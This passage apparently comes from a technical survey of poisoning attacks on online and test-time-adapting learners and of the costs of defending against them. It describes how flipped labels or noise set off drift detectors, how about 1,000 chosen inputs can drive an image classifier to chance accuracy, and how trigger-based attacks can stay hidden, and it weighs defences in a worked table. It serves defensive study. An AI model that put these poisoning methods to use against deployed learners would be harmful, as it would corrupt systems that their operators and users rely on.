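Many systems use a separate drift detector to decide when to forget. If poison triggers the detector, the learner discards honest data just as hostile data arrive. *Online AutoML* (2026) gives an example from networks of connected devices. For one classifier trained without a defence, the EDDM detector flagged no drift on clean data, but flagged it 15 times when the attacker had flipped 40 percent of the labels and 10 times when the attacker had flipped all of them. Adding noise at the 40 percent rate, instead of flipping labels, produced 24 detections. The counts varied widely between classifiers, and two other detectors were less sensitive, so an operator cannot tell from the presence or number of alarms whether the cause is drift or poison.

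Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, study detectors that warn when malicious software has changed. They find that attacks designed for a malware classifier work differently on the detector, because the two differ in purpose and technique. Testing the classifier alone therefore doesn't show how the two behave together under attack.

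Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabeled inputs it meets in use, typically making the model more confident in its own predictions. Nobody checks these inputs, and *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reports earlier experiments showing that a few poisoned ones can substantially reduce accuracy. In an early demonstration, *Lethean Attack* (Perry, 2020) used about 1,000 chosen inputs to reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 90 percent to 10 percent, the level of random guessing. Random noise had no effect, and ordinary image corruption caused much slower forgetting.

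Newer attacks are harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that makes the model misclassify inputs carrying a particular trigger while its other predictions look normal. Detection rules based on overall accuracy or false alarms would probably miss it.

As a defence, Perry proposes allowing only updates that agree to some extent with past ones. He notes that this would hinder adaptation to abrupt changes and suits gradual drift better. Skipping inputs about which the model was already confident slowed his attack but didn't stop it.

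### What the defences cost in real adaptation

Every defence that slows an attacker also slows the response to some real changes, because a learner can't tell a real change from a convincing imitation from the readings alone. The next table gives estimates of both effects in the running example, calculated from the recursions with each defence applied without the others.

| Defence | Limit on the attacker | Cost when the change is real |
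|---|---|---|
| Bounded influence (WoLF with c = 2) | One reading moves the estimate by at most 0.1 | Halving the error after a jump of 10 takes 41 readings instead of 7 |
| At most one reading in ten from any source | A single source holds at most 15% of the weight, not 63% after ten readings | A change that only one source sees moves the estimate at most 15% of the way |
| Learning only from a verified tenth of the outcomes | No influence through false outcomes | Error variance rises from 0.095 to at least 0.27 |
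| Slow reference model (gain 0.01) | Ten readings of 3 above the truth move it by 0.29 instead of 1.9 | Error variance of 0.50 instead of 0.095 |
| Halting when false alarms exceed 0.5% | Larger shifts stop the updates | A genuine shift of 0.4 standard deviations also stops them |

Bounding the influence of each observation loses little accuracy when large errors are rare, but it doesn't stop a patient attacker. By the ceiling formula, if the filter rejects readings beyond three standard deviations, an attacker who controls 10 percent of them can hold the estimate about 0.35 away from the truth, slightly more than the filter's typical error of 0.31. The same calculation for WoLF gives roughly 0.2.

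**Per-source limits** act on ν, which sets the ceiling. They should apply within the memory length and not only over a day, since a short memory is vulnerable to bursts. They fail if one person can easily open many accounts, so each source must be hard to create. The limits do little harm when many sources would report a real change, but if a new fraud trick first appears at one shop, they delay the most useful evidence.

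Delaying updates and verifying outcomes protects the learner from false outcomes, but not from an attacker who chooses which genuine cases it sees. Some outcomes need checking even without an attacker; *FraudFox* notes that some orders labeled as fraud are not. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data until there are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, for example for 24 hours, and only then training on them. This delay is acceptable if conditions change over weeks, but if they change within hours, it may do more harm than the poisoned data.

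The operator can return to a slow reference model, but a disagreement between the fast and slow models doesn't prove an attack. On the running example's random walk, the typical gap between the two estimates from normal drift alone is 0.63. Ten hostile readings, each 3 above the truth, separate them by 1.6, about 2.5 times the typical gap. An alarm set at three times the typical gap would miss this attack, and a much tighter one would often go off during ordinary drift.

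Halting updates is the most harmful defence when the data drift, because real drift also triggers false alarms. If an alarm goes off whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations from the estimate, the false-alarm rate for honest readings is 0.27 percent when the estimate is right and 2.3 percent when the true value has moved by one standard deviation. A rule that halts updates when the alarm rate exceeds 0.5 percent would then freeze the model during many of the changes that forgetting is meant to handle. An attacker can also send junk data to trigger the halt. Halting makes sense if someone can review the data quickly and restart the learner, or if an outdated model is much less dangerous than a corrupted one.

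Verified outcomes are more useful for checking the fast filter than as its only training data. The operator can verify a small random sample of outcomes held out from training, and train the fast filter on all the other observations, with limits on the influence of each observation and each source. If the slow reference predicts the sample better than the fast filter, the operator switches to the slow reference. Poisoned outcomes can't distort this comparison because the sample is verified, and after a real change the fast filter soon predicts the sample better.

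The more outcomes the operator verifies, the sooner a shift can be detected. Establishing a lasting shift of 1 at two standard errors takes about four verified readings, and a shift of 0.5 takes about 16. If the operator verifies 5 percent of outcomes, the smaller shift takes about 320 readings to detect, or 30 memory lengths. Verifying more outcomes right after a drift alarm, when the fast filter and the reference disagree most, shortens this delay without adding checks in calm periods.
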